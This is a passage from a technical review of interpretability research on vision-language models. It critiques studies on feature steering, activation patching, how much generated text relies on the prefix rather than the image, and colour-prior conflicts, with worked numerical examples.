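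Steering is unlikely to have changed the answers only by disrupting the model in general, since many features each moved the answer towards the images that activate them. But Pach and colleagues passed the autoencoder's decoded vectors to the rest of LLaVA, so if the unsteered answers came from LLaVA without the autoencoder, some of the change is due to the reconstruction. They also set the feature to 100 in all 576 tokens, although a real pencil would activate it mainly in the tokens where the encoder represents the pencil.

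Not every feature can be used this way. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how common steerable features are in CLIP alone. They set one feature at a time to a high value in every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their steerability score uses the squared changes in probability. A feature that spreads all the probability evenly over $n$ words scores about $1/n$, so their threshold of 0.1 includes features that concentrate the probability on roughly ten words or fewer.

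In the deeper layers, 10 to 15% of features passed. In layer 11 the count was 1,322 of 12,000, including about 100 that moved nearly all the probability to one word. A similar proportion of neurons passed, but a dictionary has many more features than a layer has neurons. A sample of a quarter of the features gave access to about 550 words, and a sample of a quarter of the neurons gave access to about 50.

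These percentages don't directly apply to generated text. CLIP compares one vector for the whole image with the vocabulary, whereas LLaVA's language model receives hundreds of patch vectors. A high score also doesn't guarantee a single meaning. Joseph and colleagues note that a feature could promote "carrot" and "organization" equally and still pass.

### Features built into the encoder

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, avoid reconstruction. They trained a version of CLIP whose final layer outputs 55,296 non-negative values, fewer than 1% of which are active for a typical image. The text encoder uses the same features, so entering a word shows which features it activates. Qin and colleagues connected the image encoder to Llama 3.1 8B and trained the combined model to answer questions about images. Its scores on four benchmarks were close to or above those of a version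 with an ordinary CLIP encoder.

They then asked the model to name the main subject of each of 50,000 ImageNet images, while simultaneously setting the features most active for the correct label to zero and raising the features for a randomly chosen other label. The answers moved away from the correct label and towards the new one. Raising many features strongly often made the model malfunction and write abnormally long replies, so they settled on a moderate strength and only one or two features.

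Reconstruction error does not complicate this result, because the language model receives the image only through the features. However, the correct label may have disappeared because its own features were removed, because the new concept displaced it, or both. Displacement probably played a part, because the answers moved further from the correct label as Qin and colleagues strengthened the new concept. Setting the correct label's features to zero without raising any others, over the same 50,000 images, would isolate the effect of removing them.

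### When a feature has carried a word

These experiments show steering, in which a researcher adds a feature and a word appears. Mediation is the claim that, without intervention, the model wrote "pencil" because the pencil in the photograph activated this feature. Steering doesn't establish that. Suppose the logit difference between "pencil" and "pen" rises by 0.1 for each unit of the pencil feature, and by 5 if the rest of the visual tokens show a pencil.

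| Image | Feature value | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pencil | 4 | 5.4 |
| No pencil | 0 | 0 |
| No pencil, feature set to 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Pencil, feature set to 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

Setting the feature to 100 moves the score almost twice as far as showing the model a real pencil does. But removing the feature from the photograph of the pencil lowers the score by only 0.4, or 7% of the total effect of 5.4. The feature can therefore produce the word, but it contributes very little when the model processes the photograph normally.

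To test mediation, a researcher could use a photograph of a pencil as the source image and the same photograph with the pencil painted out as the base image. The researcher runs the model on the source image but uses the difference edit to change feature $k$ in every token from its source-run value $z_k^s$ to its base-run value $z_k^b$. The lost fraction is the share of the total effect that this edit removes, like the 1/5 for the banana's object tokens. Because a dictionary may split one concept among several features that can substitute for one another, the researcher should also reset related features together.

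The control is the same edit with random features. Each change must have the same norm as the original change in the same token, or the comparison only shows that larger changes have larger effects. Other features active in those tokens are a stricter control than random directions, which may barely affect the model.

The researcher should also vary the size of the intervention by adding $t\,(z_k^b - z_k^s)\,d_k$ for values of $t$ from 0 to 1. A mediator should affect the score within this range. If the word disappears only at $t = 20$, the experiment again demonstrates only steering, meaning that the direction can suppress the word.

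None of the three studies reports such a test on generated text. The experiment that suppressed the knife feature comes closest, because the photograph had activated that feature. But it set the feature to a negative value, which does more than undo the knives' effect, since the feature would be at or near zero in a photograph without knives. Joseph and colleagues also suppressed features that the image had activated, in their case features for writing. This made CLIP less likely to misclassify an object because of a misleading word written on the photograph, but the outcome is a class label rather than generated text.

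### A linear code for position

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, come closer to the ordinary run, although their directions lie in the language model and not in the encoder's output. They studied the hidden state at the word that names an object, such as "dog" in a question about a dog. They placed rendered objects in each cell of a 4 by 4 grid on natural backgrounds. If $\phi(o; i, j)$ is the hidden state at the name of object $o$ when the object is in cell $(i, j)$, and $\bar\phi(o)$ is its average over all cells, the code for that cell is

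$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\left[\phi(o; i, j) - \bar\phi(o)\right]$$

Subtracting the average removes what identifies the object, and averaging over $N$ objects leaves what they share when they are in the same cell. In the middle layers, the 16 codes form an approximate grid when projected onto a horizontal and a vertical direction.

Kang and colleagues tested where position matters by swapping hidden states between runs on a photograph and its mirror image and measuring what share of the change in the answer each swap reproduced. Swapping the visual tokens worked in early layers, swapping all the text tokens worked in later ones, and swapping only the object words worked in a narrow band of middle layers. This fits the text-mediated route that Salazar and colleagues found for relations.

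As a control, they swapped between images that differed in colour. The shares ranged from about −20 to 20, which they treated as noise. But changing colours barely affects whether the model answers "left" or "right", so the denominator is close to zero and the share has little meaning. The raw change in log-probability would have been a better measure for this control.

They then changed positions directly by adding the code for one cell to an object word and subtracting the code for its mirror image. On 100 COCO photographs, codes from the right side of the grid made "right" more probable, and codes from the left side did the same for "left". Across 11 models, codes chosen to contradict the model's answer reversed its preference between the two words in a median of about 64% of cases, compared with 29.5% for noise vectors of the same length.

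The noise control makes this stronger evidence than the experiments with sparse features, but the change is large, reversing nearly a third of answers even when its direction is random. The paper describes scaling each code to five times the length of the hidden state, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the length stays approximately the same. The direction also isn't specific to one meaning, since in LLaVA-1.5-7B, codes that differed only in height changed the model's preference between "front" and "behind" as well.

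Kang and colleagues also examined unedited runs of LLaVA-1.5-7B and the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision. When these models answered incorrectly, the positions read from their object words also tended to be wrong. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if the models normally use the code.

### Can a patched direction mislead?

A direction can pass a patching test even if the model never uses it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) constructs such a direction by adding two others. The first, called disconnected, varies with the concept but doesn't affect later layers. The second, called dormant, could affect the output but doesn't vary in ordinary runs. Patching along their sum changes the dormant direction according to the concept's value in the disconnected one, which changes the output.

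Their smallest example is a network that turns a number $x$ into $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first number in $h$ is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries the signal. Let the base input be 1 and the source input be 5.

| Patch from source to base | $h$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole vector | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
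| Along (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch produces the full effect without changing $h_3$. The lost fraction doesn't show this, because resetting the same direction in the source run gives $(3, -2, 5)$ and an output of 1, which removes the whole effect. Only the value of $h_2$ reveals the problem, because $h_2$ is zero in every ordinary run.

Makelov and colleagues report a similar case in GPT-2, where the task was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Patching one direction in a feed-forward layer lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, although patching the whole layer raised it by 8%. They expect such directions to be common in feed-forward layers, because the output weights map a large part of the layer's activation space to zero.

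In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues test a direction by discarding the part that later weights map to zero and patching along the rest. If the effect shrinks greatly, they suspect an illusion. When Wu and colleagues apply this test to $(0, 0, 1)$, which is plainly the right direction in the small network, only 20% of the effect remains.

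The same calculation leaves the misleading direction with 40% of its effect, so the right direction loses more in this test. Wu and colleagues add that the original code rescales the remaining part to length 1, and they expect this to make the problem worse. In this network, however, rescaling restores the full effect of both directions. The test then detects neither, so it still fails to separate them.

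Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patches in feed-forward layers changed the model's answer to the expected name in at most 4.2% of cases. More fundamentally, they argue that natural activations will usually vary along directions that later layers ignore, and that patching these directions reveals facts about the network's geometry. This is a fair defence of patching as a way to discover what a network can do, but not as a way to establish mediation, because an ordinary run of the small network never changes $h_2$.

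*Whose Effect Is It?* suggests comparing the direction's effect with that of patching the whole state at the same site, as a partial check. To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output the other way. Methods that train a direction to have a large effect tend to find such parts. On one benchmark of language models, a trained direction scored a median of two to three times as much as the whole state. The check would catch the GPT-2 case but not the small network, where the misleading direction and the whole vector both give 5.

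### Do the visual studies rule this out?

The way these studies find their directions gives some protection. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild natural activations, without regard to the output. In the small network it would learn $(1, 0, 1)$, the only direction in which $h$ varies, because a feature along $(1, 1, 0)$ would rebuild $h$ badly. Kang and colleagues' codes are differences between averages of natural states, so they weren't trained for their effect on the output either.

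Steering a feature to a large value weakens that protection. If a feature's direction contains a stray dormant component of 0.02, a feature value of 4 adds 0.08 to the dormant direction, but a value of 100 adds 2. Joseph and colleagues' score allows the most steerable features to be selected from thousands, and this selection may also favour features with such a component. *Whose Effect Is It?* doesn't settle the matter, because it measures the effects of values copied between runs, while steering sets the value directly.

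The architecture also matters. LLaVA's connector turns each vector into a longer one, so it doesn't have to discard any direction of the encoder's output, although later layers may not use some of them. In Sparse CLIP, the connector compresses 55,296 values into the language model's much shorter vectors, so it must lose many directions. Neither study examines whether its edits act through parts of the language model that real images would leave inactive.

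The effect of editing sparse features would be easy to compare with the effect of replacing the encoder's complete output. In LLaVA-1.5, all image information reaches the language model through that output, so replacing it gives exactly the total effect. If an edit with natural feature values changed the logit difference by more than the total effect, that would show that the rest of the image representation had been shifting the difference in the opposite direction.

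Kang and colleagues' mirror swaps replace the whole hidden state at an object word, so they show that this site carries position in ordinary runs. The position codes still need a test that patches only the part of the state along the horizontal and vertical directions. Such a patch uses the natural difference between the two runs, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a strength. If it reproduced most of the whole-state effect, and equally long changes along other directions did not, that would be good evidence that the two directions carry the stated position. The mixed state might still activate a dormant path, which the researcher could check by holding later neurons within their ordinary ranges, as Liu and Chen did in text models.

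## Does the text keep depending on the image as it grows?

A model that has written "A man is walking his dog on a" will probably continue with "leash" even if it loses access to the visual tokens at that point, because the word "dog" makes "leash" likely. But the model wrote "dog" because of the image, so the image still affects "leash" through the text. From the second word onward, the image affects each new word both through the model's internal representations and through the words already written, called the prefix.

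If $V$ is the image, $W_{<t}$ the prefix and $W_t$ the next word, the two paths are

$$V \to W_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad V \to W_{<t} \to W_t$$

The prefix is therefore a mediator, and an unusual one because anyone can read it. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar graph step by step. The image and the prompt stay the same, while each new word is added to the text that the next step receives. The path through the prefix can also carry errors. In the paper's example, a model that has written "knife" goes on to mention a fork that isn't in the image.

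### Two images and two prefixes

To separate the paths, the researcher pairs each of two images with each of two prefixes and uses teacher forcing to score the same next word in all four cases. Let $Y(x, w)$ be the log-probability of that word given image $x$ and prefix $w$, and let $w_s$ and $w_b$ be the prefixes that the model writes for the source and base images. Then

$$\mathrm{NDE} = Y(x_s, w_b) - Y(x_b, w_b), \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = Y(x_b, w_s) - Y(x_b, w_b)$$

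In this invented example, the source image shows a man with a dog and the base image shows the man alone. The neutral prefix, "A man is walking down the street with a", doesn't mention a dog.

| Image | Prefix | Log-probability of "leash" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Dog | −0.5 | 61% |
| No dog | Dog | −1.2 | 30% |
| Dog | Neutral | −6.0 | 0.25% |
| No dog | Neutral | −7.0 | 0.09% |

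The total effect is −0.5 − (−7.0) = 6.5. With the neutral prefix, changing the image adds 1.0, which is the direct effect. With the no-dog image, changing the prefix adds 5.8, which is the indirect effect. The interaction is 6.5 − 1.0 − 5.8 = −0.3. By this measure, the prefix mediates 89% of the image's effect on "leash".

The direct effect isn't negligible, though. With the dog prefix in place, removing the dog from the image lowers the probability of "leash" from 61% to 30%. Measured in probabilities instead of log-probabilities, the indirect effect is only about half of the total.

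Image information can still reach the hidden states at the question and prefix positions when the words are held fixed. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* found that the question tokens alone can hold enough of this information for the model to answer. The direct effect in this design includes all of the image's influence through these hidden states, and excludes only its influence on which words the model wrote.

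The neutral prefix also has to be text that the model would write for the base image. If the researcher makes up a prefix, the comparison measures how that text affects the next word, but not how changing the image affects the next word through the text. If the model samples its words at random, the researcher needs to average over many prefixes for each image.

### When the model writes freely

If a researcher instead lets the model write a separate caption for each image, the two captions will match up to some word and then diverge. After the first differing word, both the image and the prefix differ, so a difference in a later word can't be attributed to either one alone. The caption for the image without a dog may also never reach a point where "leash" could follow.

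In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri and colleagues had InternVL2-76B describe 80 COCO images with and without knockouts, then used another language model to compare the objects in the two descriptions. They scored the match with F1, which combines the share of the original objects that the altered description keeps with the share of its objects that were in the original. Because the comparison is noisy, even knockouts that barely matter score about 0.8 rather than 1.

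When the generated words could not attend to the image in any layer, the descriptions still reached an F1 of 0.4, using information from the question's tokens. But small objects such as toothpaste and a smartphone were missing, and an officer's white cap was described as black. When the generated words could attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the model, F1 returned almost to its ceiling.

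Some of the loss may come from the text the model has already written. Given a photograph of pigeons around a bagel and a plastic spoon, the model under the knockout wrote that a pigeon was defecating from a ledge, then described the droppings in mid-air and the humour of the scene. It may have left out the spoon because it could no longer retrieve it, or because its earlier sentences had led the description to another subject.

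The F1 was zero when the question's tokens could not attend to the image, even though the generated words still could. Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the question's tokens hold an essential summary of the image. But this knockout also stops the prompt's last position from attending to the image, and the model produces its first word there. The replies began with "I'm sorry", which makes further apology likely. Forcing the reply to begin with "The image shows" and scoring the words after it would show how much of the failure comes from the missing summary.

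Kaduri and colleagues also tested how much information a finished description contains by itself. They gave InternVL2's descriptions to GPT-4 and asked it yes/no questions about the images. GPT-4 answered 73.2% correctly, compared with 84.8% for InternVL2 with the images. Both scored 86.7% on colour, but on recognising celebrities GPT-4 scored 35.9% and InternVL2 83.2%. Because GPT-4 is a different model, the gap doesn't purely measure lost content, but the pattern suggests that a description conveys mostly what it happens to mention.

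### Removing the visual tokens midway

Attention to the image usually falls as a reply gets longer. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) calls this visual forgetting and measures how much accuracy depends on the image by removing it at different stages of reasoning. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, ran a larger removal test on eight models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Molmo2 families, with 2 to 38 billion parameters. After a set number of generated tokens, they deleted the keys and values of all visual tokens from every layer's cache and let the model finish.

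The four image benchmarks used were HallusionBench (yes/no questions about misleading images), MMStar (mixed perception and reasoning), WeMath (mathematics) and LogicVista (logic). The table gives the accuracy of two Qwen3-VL models in percent.

| Benchmark | Model size | No removal | After 50 tokens | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 8B | 73.8 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 73.9 | 73.8 |
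| MMStar | 8B | 68.0 | 64.2 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.6 |
| WeMath | 8B | 72.3 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| LogicVista | 8B | 50.9 | 34.4 | 42.9 | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| LogicVista | 32B | 51.6 | 27.9 | 35.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

Early removal lowers accuracy a lot on mathematics and logic but hardly at all on HallusionBench. Sammani and Deligiannis regard 200 tokens as the best general point for removal, since most models lose little accuracy when removal happens then or later. The larger Qwen3-VL is an exception on LogicVista, where it still loses 5.6 points at 200 tokens and 4.0 at 300.

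Many of the late results are less informative than they look because the averages include replies that ended before the removal and so could not be affected by it. On HallusionBench, the 4-billion-parameter model's replies average only 109 tokens. Sammani and Deligiannis also report the share of prompt tokens removed, counting it as zero if a reply ended before the removal or became longer than the original. For the 8-billion-parameter model on HallusionBench, this share falls from 53.5% at 50 tokens to 1.3% at 200. Unchanged accuracy is therefore good evidence at 50 tokens but almost none at 200. When only some replies reach the removal point, the average understates the loss among them. For example, if a third of the LogicVista replies reached token 200, an average loss of 1.8 points would mean a loss of 5.4 points among those replies.

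The video results are similar but less uniform. Removing the visual tokens after 50 generated tokens did not change the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's accuracy on either video benchmark, but the 32-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell from 68.0% to 62.5% on one of them, MVBench.

In a second experiment, Sammani and Deligiannis removed the visual tokens from the last layers before generation began, so the question's tokens also lost access to them in those layers. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 73.1% on WeMath when the visual tokens were removed from the last five layers, 70.5% for the last ten and 52.1% for the last fifteen. This agrees with the knockouts that placed most of the transfer from image to text in the middle layers.

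The image still influences the text after the visual tokens are deleted. The words already written remain, and the cache keeps the keys and values for those words and the question, which contain image information from before the deletion. The experiment therefore measures only how much the model still depends on direct access to the visual tokens.

### What the text has already stated

A fixed number of tokens only roughly indicates when the visual tokens stop mattering. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) examined whether this point depends on what the text already contains. Their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, had to count the objects of one colour in synthetic scenes with six or seven objects. They blocked the answer's positions from attending to the image and left all earlier states unchanged.

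Blocking the image from the start of the answer had no effect when the model gave the number immediately, because the question's positions already held the information it needed. When the model first reasoned in up to 120 words, the same block lowered accuracy. Starting the block after 32 tokens caused about two thirds of that loss, and starting it after 64 tokens caused little. For counting objects in photographs, the loss was already small when the block started after 32 tokens.

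Giving the model a written list of every object's colour, shape and location removed the loss entirely. The same list without the colours did not, and neither did unrelated text of the same length. In another test, the model first had to say which quadrant contained a unique object and then count the objects of one colour there. Listing the colours in the first answer protected the second answer, but giving only the correct quadrant, "lower left", did not, because it contains no colour information.

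Osaka and colleagues then replaced the visual tokens' keys and values with those from a different scene, either before or after the model had written the colours it needed. The earlier swap shifted the answers towards the number in the other scene, and the later swap had a smaller effect. This comes close to the two-by-two design because the words stay the same while the image changes, although the cached states for the question and the prefix still come from the original scene.

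Even with an identical prefix, the effect of blocking attention to the image later depended on whether the question's positions had been able to attend to the image. Two models can therefore produce the same text but depend on the visual tokens to different degrees.

Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, compared whole replies by teacher forcing. They blocked attention in windows of nine layers in LLaVA-1.5-13B, Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If $p$ is the probability of a reply of $L$ tokens and $\hat p$ its probability under the block, their score is

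$$\Delta = \frac{\hat{p}^{1/L} - p^{1/L}}{p^{1/L}} \times 100$$

The $L$-th root keeps long replies from dominating. Without it, a 5% fall in the probability of each of 125 tokens would lower the probability of the whole reply by 99.8%. But the root also hides effects on single tokens. If one of the 125 tokens becomes a hundred times less likely and the others don't change, $\Delta$ is only −3.6%.

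For captions, the position that predicts the next word kept taking information directly from the image in all three models. For questions about charts, Saporita and colleagues scored the final answer separately, with the model's written reasoning already in the prompt. Blocking the other text positions from the image had little effect in Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL and a somewhat larger effect in LLaVA-1.5. The reasoning apparently already contained most of what the answer required.

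Saporita and colleagues also scored individual words. In LLaVA-1.5's captions, blocking those text positions from the image lowered the probability of "food" by only 1.25%. Because "food" usually follows "a plate of" or "a bowl of", they conclude that the word comes from captioning patterns rather than visual identification. This conclusion overlooks the indirect effect. The model may have written "a plate of" because the photograph shows a plate of food, in which case "food" depends on the image just as "leash" does.

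The words with the largest drops also don't describe the image. For charts, they include "examine" (−76.9% in Llama 3.2 Vision) and "look" (−69.9%). The model probably writes "we must examine the chart" because it has received a chart, so these drops may reflect the presence of an image more than its content. Patching between two charts would leave "examine" unchanged and isolate the words that differ.

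### Separate scores for image, question and prefix

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Drives the Probability Game of VLMs?*, propose three "causal drives", which score a fixed reply at every step. Let $v$ be the image, $q$ the question, and $P_0(w_{\le t})$ the probability of the first $t$ tokens with a null image and an empty question. The visual, question and prefix drives, in bits, are

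$$\mathrm{VCD}_t = \log_2 \frac{P(w_{\le t} \mid v, \varnothing)}{P_0(w_{\le t})}$$

$$\mathrm{QCD}_t = \log_2 \frac{\sum_{v'} P(v')\,P(w_{\le t} \mid v', q)}{P_0(w_{\le t})}$$

$$\mathrm{PCD}_t = \log_2 \frac{\sum_{v', q'} P(v')\,P(q' \mid v')\,P(w_t \mid w_{<t}, v', q')}{P_0(w_{\le t})}$$

The sums cover a sample of about 20 images or image–question pairs from the benchmark. In Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B, the visual and question drives tended to fall as the reply grew, while the prefix drive rose quickly and stayed high. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as a shift from the question and the image to the text already written.

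They present the sums as an adjustment for confounding. The image influences both the prefix and the next word, so the two would be associated across a collection of finished captions even if the prefix had no effect. Someone who can only observe captions has to adjust for this. The four values in the leash example need no adjustment because the researcher sets the image, the question and the prefix.

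Averaging over other images makes the score measure how much a prefix supports a word across the benchmark's images. That may be worth knowing, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote the word for this image.

Xiao and colleagues test the adjustment by comparing their scores with results for 100 randomly drawn contexts. The question drive was off by 5.4 bits on average and the prefix drive by 2.0, against 7.8 and 3.7 for measures of statistical association. These averages imply reductions of 31% and 45%, slightly less than the 34.8% and 47.1% the paper reports. The comparison favours the drives from the start, because the random contexts estimate the same kind of average that the drives compute from fewer contexts, while the association measures use different formulas.

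The prefix drive has a more serious problem. Its numerator is the probability of one token, and its denominator is the probability of the whole reply so far. Suppose every token has probability 1/2 whatever the image, question or prefix, so that nothing influences anything. Then

$$\mathrm{PCD}_t = \log_2 \frac{1/2}{(1/2)^t} = t - 1$$

After 20 tokens, the prefix drive is 19 bits, while the other two are zero. Xiao and colleagues justify the formula by noting that the prefix has probability 1 once the researcher fixes it. That is true, but the score then counts that certainty as an effect of the prefix, so some of the reported rise comes from the definition itself.

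The fall in the visual drive is also hard to interpret because this score accumulates over the reply. If the image stopped affecting the reply, the curve would flatten. A falling curve means that the image, without the question, makes the later tokens less likely.

Visual drive measured with an empty question can easily be negative even when the answer depends heavily on the image. Suppose someone asks how many dogs are in a photograph and the model answers "two", which has probability 0.9 with the image and 0.2 without it. The image adds 2.2 bits to the answer's log-probability. With no question, the model would describe the photograph instead of giving a number. If "two" then has probability 0.0001 with the image and 0.0002 without it, the visual drive is −1 bit.

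Xiao and colleagues' data show this pattern. They scored answers on VLMBias, a benchmark where a model's answer may follow either the image or the model's prior expectations. The visual drive averaged −7.8 bits for answers that followed expectations and −5.6 bits for answers that followed the image. It separated the two groups fairly well (AUROC 0.75), so it has some use for ranking answers. But because both averages are negative, a negative value doesn't show that the model suppressed the image, which is how the paper interprets it for a small cluster of replies.

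In a simpler check in the same paper, closer to the two-by-two design, Xiao and colleagues kept each reply fixed and removed one source at a time. The mean token probability fell from 0.72 to 0.65 without the image, to 0.44 without the question and to 0.03 without the prefix. The fall to 0.65 estimates the direct effect of the image, since the question and prefix stay in place. However, removing the prefix makes the model score a word from the middle of a sentence as if it began the reply, so much of the fall to 0.03 probably reflects the loss of grammatical context. Replacing the prefix with a neutral one avoids this problem.

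### Late words in long reasoning

Words late in a response may depend on the image even if the model no longer needs the visual tokens to generate them. Suppose a model reads the number 40 off a chart in its first sentence and uses it in calculations over the next ten. Deleting the visual tokens after the first sentence may leave the answer unchanged, because the number is already in the text. But a chart showing a different number would have changed the calculation and the answer, so "visual forgetting" is a misleading name for such a case.

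The written reasoning also carries information from the original image after that image is replaced. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let 15 models reason about one image, then replaced it with a similar image that calls for a different answer. They kept the written reasoning, so the model had the base image with the source prefix, then added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" and let the model continue. The largest reasoning version of Qwen3-VL answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it saw only the second image, but 34.1% after the swap. In the 32-billion-parameter models, accuracy fell by 48.3 percentage points in the version trained to reason at length and by 17.9 points in the ordinary version.

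The kept reasoning already includes an answer to the first image, which the model can repeat, so the result is weak evidence of how much each reasoning step contributes. The direct effect also depends on what comes after the prefix. With the same second image and earlier reasoning, the same large model recovered to 85.4% when the request to check the image came in a new user message. So a small direct effect at one point in a reply doesn't mean the model has lost the ability to use the image.

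*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) changes the text while keeping the image fixed. Its model, CapImagine, writes out imagined visual steps before answering. When another language model rewrote these steps to lead to a wrong conclusion, CapImagine's answers changed markedly, which shows that they depend on the text. But the new steps came from that rewriting rather than from showing CapImagine a different image, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the image's effect on the answer passes through the text.

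Showing the image again can still help. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reinserted the image at regular intervals during reasoning and improved on ordinary reasoning by about 1.5%. The paper takes this as evidence that visual forgetting is the fundamental cause of the lost accuracy. But reinsertion may also help by giving the model a new representation of the image, since a later copy can draw on the question and the reasoning, while visual tokens placed before the question cannot. Inserting the copy right after the question, before any reasoning, would show how much of the gain comes from this.

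## When the text contradicts the image, where does the error arise?

Suppose a model answers "yellow" when asked the colour of a blue banana in a photograph. The vision encoder may have failed to capture the colour, so the language model never received it. Or the visual tokens may have carried "blue", and later layers overrode it with what the model had learned about bananas. A better encoder would fix only the first kind of error.

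### Images that contradict prior knowledge

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, built the Visual CounterFact dataset for such conflicts. They chose 575 objects with a typical colour, using a survey in which people listed the features of everyday things and suggestions from GPT-4o. For each object, they started with a picture on a white background, outlined the object with a segmentation model and shifted the hue inside the outline, keeping the texture and shading. A second part of the dataset reverses the relative size of two objects, so that, for example, a fly is bigger than a strawberry.

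Models seldom give an object's usual colour when the image shows a different one. When asked "What color is this strawberry?", three 7-billion-parameter models (LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek Janus-Pro) named the altered colour 82 to 84% of the time. They were right on 82 to 87% of unaltered pictures, so the conflict lowered each model's accuracy by about four points at most. Most of the remaining errors were disagreements about shade, such as gold versus orange.

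The models made the opposite mistake far more often, giving the colour in the picture when the question was about the usual colour. When asked the colour of "most" strawberries, they gave the usual colour for 84 to 87% of the unaltered pictures but only 38 to 47% of the altered ones.

### Is the colour present when the answer is wrong?

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* uses 493 of the colour images to argue that the blue-banana error occurs because the object's usual colour overrides the colour shown. The paper tests ten models with up to 72 billion parameters, comparing images where the model answered with the shown colour to images where it answered with the usual colour.

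Its first test uses linear probes, which reached an AUROC above 0.86 a tenth of the way through the language model in all seven smaller models. Their average confidence differed by at most 0.022 between the two groups of images. The second test measures the distance between the hidden states for the altered image and those for the original. The average distance in the first group was 0.81 to 1.20 times that in the second. Any colour information in the early layers must have come from the encoder, so these results count against a complete encoder failure.

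The probe and distance results are weaker evidence than they look. The paper acknowledges that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test. Its probes seem to separate altered images from originals, and they could do this by detecting that a strawberry looks odd, without distinguishing blue from green. The distance is similarly unspecific because it counts every difference between the two runs.

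The paper's division of images into successes and failures is also doubtful. It counts an image as a failure if the usual colour's logit exceeds the shown colour's at the last position of the prompt. By this rule, InternVL2-8B failed on 212 of the 493 images, or 43%. But in a later steering test, the same model had an accuracy of 83.6% on 293 of these images before steering. If those images are typical, the model was wrong on only about 81 of the 493, so it answered more than half of the supposed failures correctly. The two colour words also ranked far down the model's list of likely next words, which suggests that its reply begins with some other word, such as "The". If the model answered many of the supposed failures correctly, it is less surprising that the colour was equally well encoded in both groups.

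The paper also reports that the gap between the two logits in the final layer predicts a model's success rate (a rank correlation of 0.847 across seven models), while the strength of encoding does not. The first correlation is close to circular, because a model succeeds when this gap is positive. The second compares raw distances across models whose hidden states have very different scales, with averages from 3.8 to 179. The comparisons within each model are better evidence.

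### What patching the whole sequence adds

The causal test copies hidden states from the run on the ordinary image into the run on the altered one. To choose a layer, the paper uses the logit lens, which applies the language head to hidden states partway through the model. At some depth, the shown colour's logit at the last position overtakes the usual colour's, and in the smaller models this crossover comes 36 to 71% of the way through. Copying the states at every position, at a layer chosen from the crossover, changed the answer from the shown colour to the usual one in 60 to 84% of images, compared with 0 to 1% when only the last position was copied.

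Replacing the hidden states at all positions with those from the ordinary run must produce that run's first word, whichever layer is chosen, because the input can affect the output only through those states. The flips therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that the chosen layer drives the decision. The flip rate measures only how often a model names the altered colour on the altered image and the usual colour on the ordinary one. The figures are consistent with this: LLaVA-NeXT's answer flipped on 82% of the images whose altered colour it had named, and in Golovanevsky and colleagues' test the same model named the usual colour on 82% of ordinary pictures. When an answer changes to a third colour, that may simply be the model's answer to the ordinary image, so the paper's explanation in terms of redundant layers is unnecessary.

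As the paper describes it, the method mostly meets the conditions for this result, because it replaces the states at every position and the altered image is a recoloured copy of the original. However, the result covers only the first word. If a reply begins "The banana is", the colour word comes later and also draws on the blue banana's cached keys and values, so the flip rate could depend on the layer. The colour words ranked lowest in LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL2-8B, which also had the lowest flip rates on images whose altered colour they had named. Repeating the patch at several layers would test whether the choice of layer matters, and a constant flip rate would confirm that the chosen layer has no special role.

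Every patch came from an ordinary image, so a patch could have turned "yellow" into "blue" only if the model called a yellow banana blue. The patches never made this change, which the paper takes as proof that the layer's influence runs in one direction.

Patching only the last position is more informative, because information from other positions can still affect the output until the final layer. Near the crossover, the logit lens already shows a preference for "blue" at the last position, but replacing that state hardly ever changes the answer. Later layers must therefore be able to read the colour again from other positions. This means the logit lens can show a decision at a layer where the answer is not yet fixed.

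The split by token type shows where those other positions are. The table lists the models in order of crossover depth and gives the number of flips in 100 images.

| Model | Depth of crossover | All positions patched | Image tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Janus-Pro-7B | 36% | 82 | 83 |
| InternVL2-26B | 37% | 72 | 72 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 40% | 60 | 58 |
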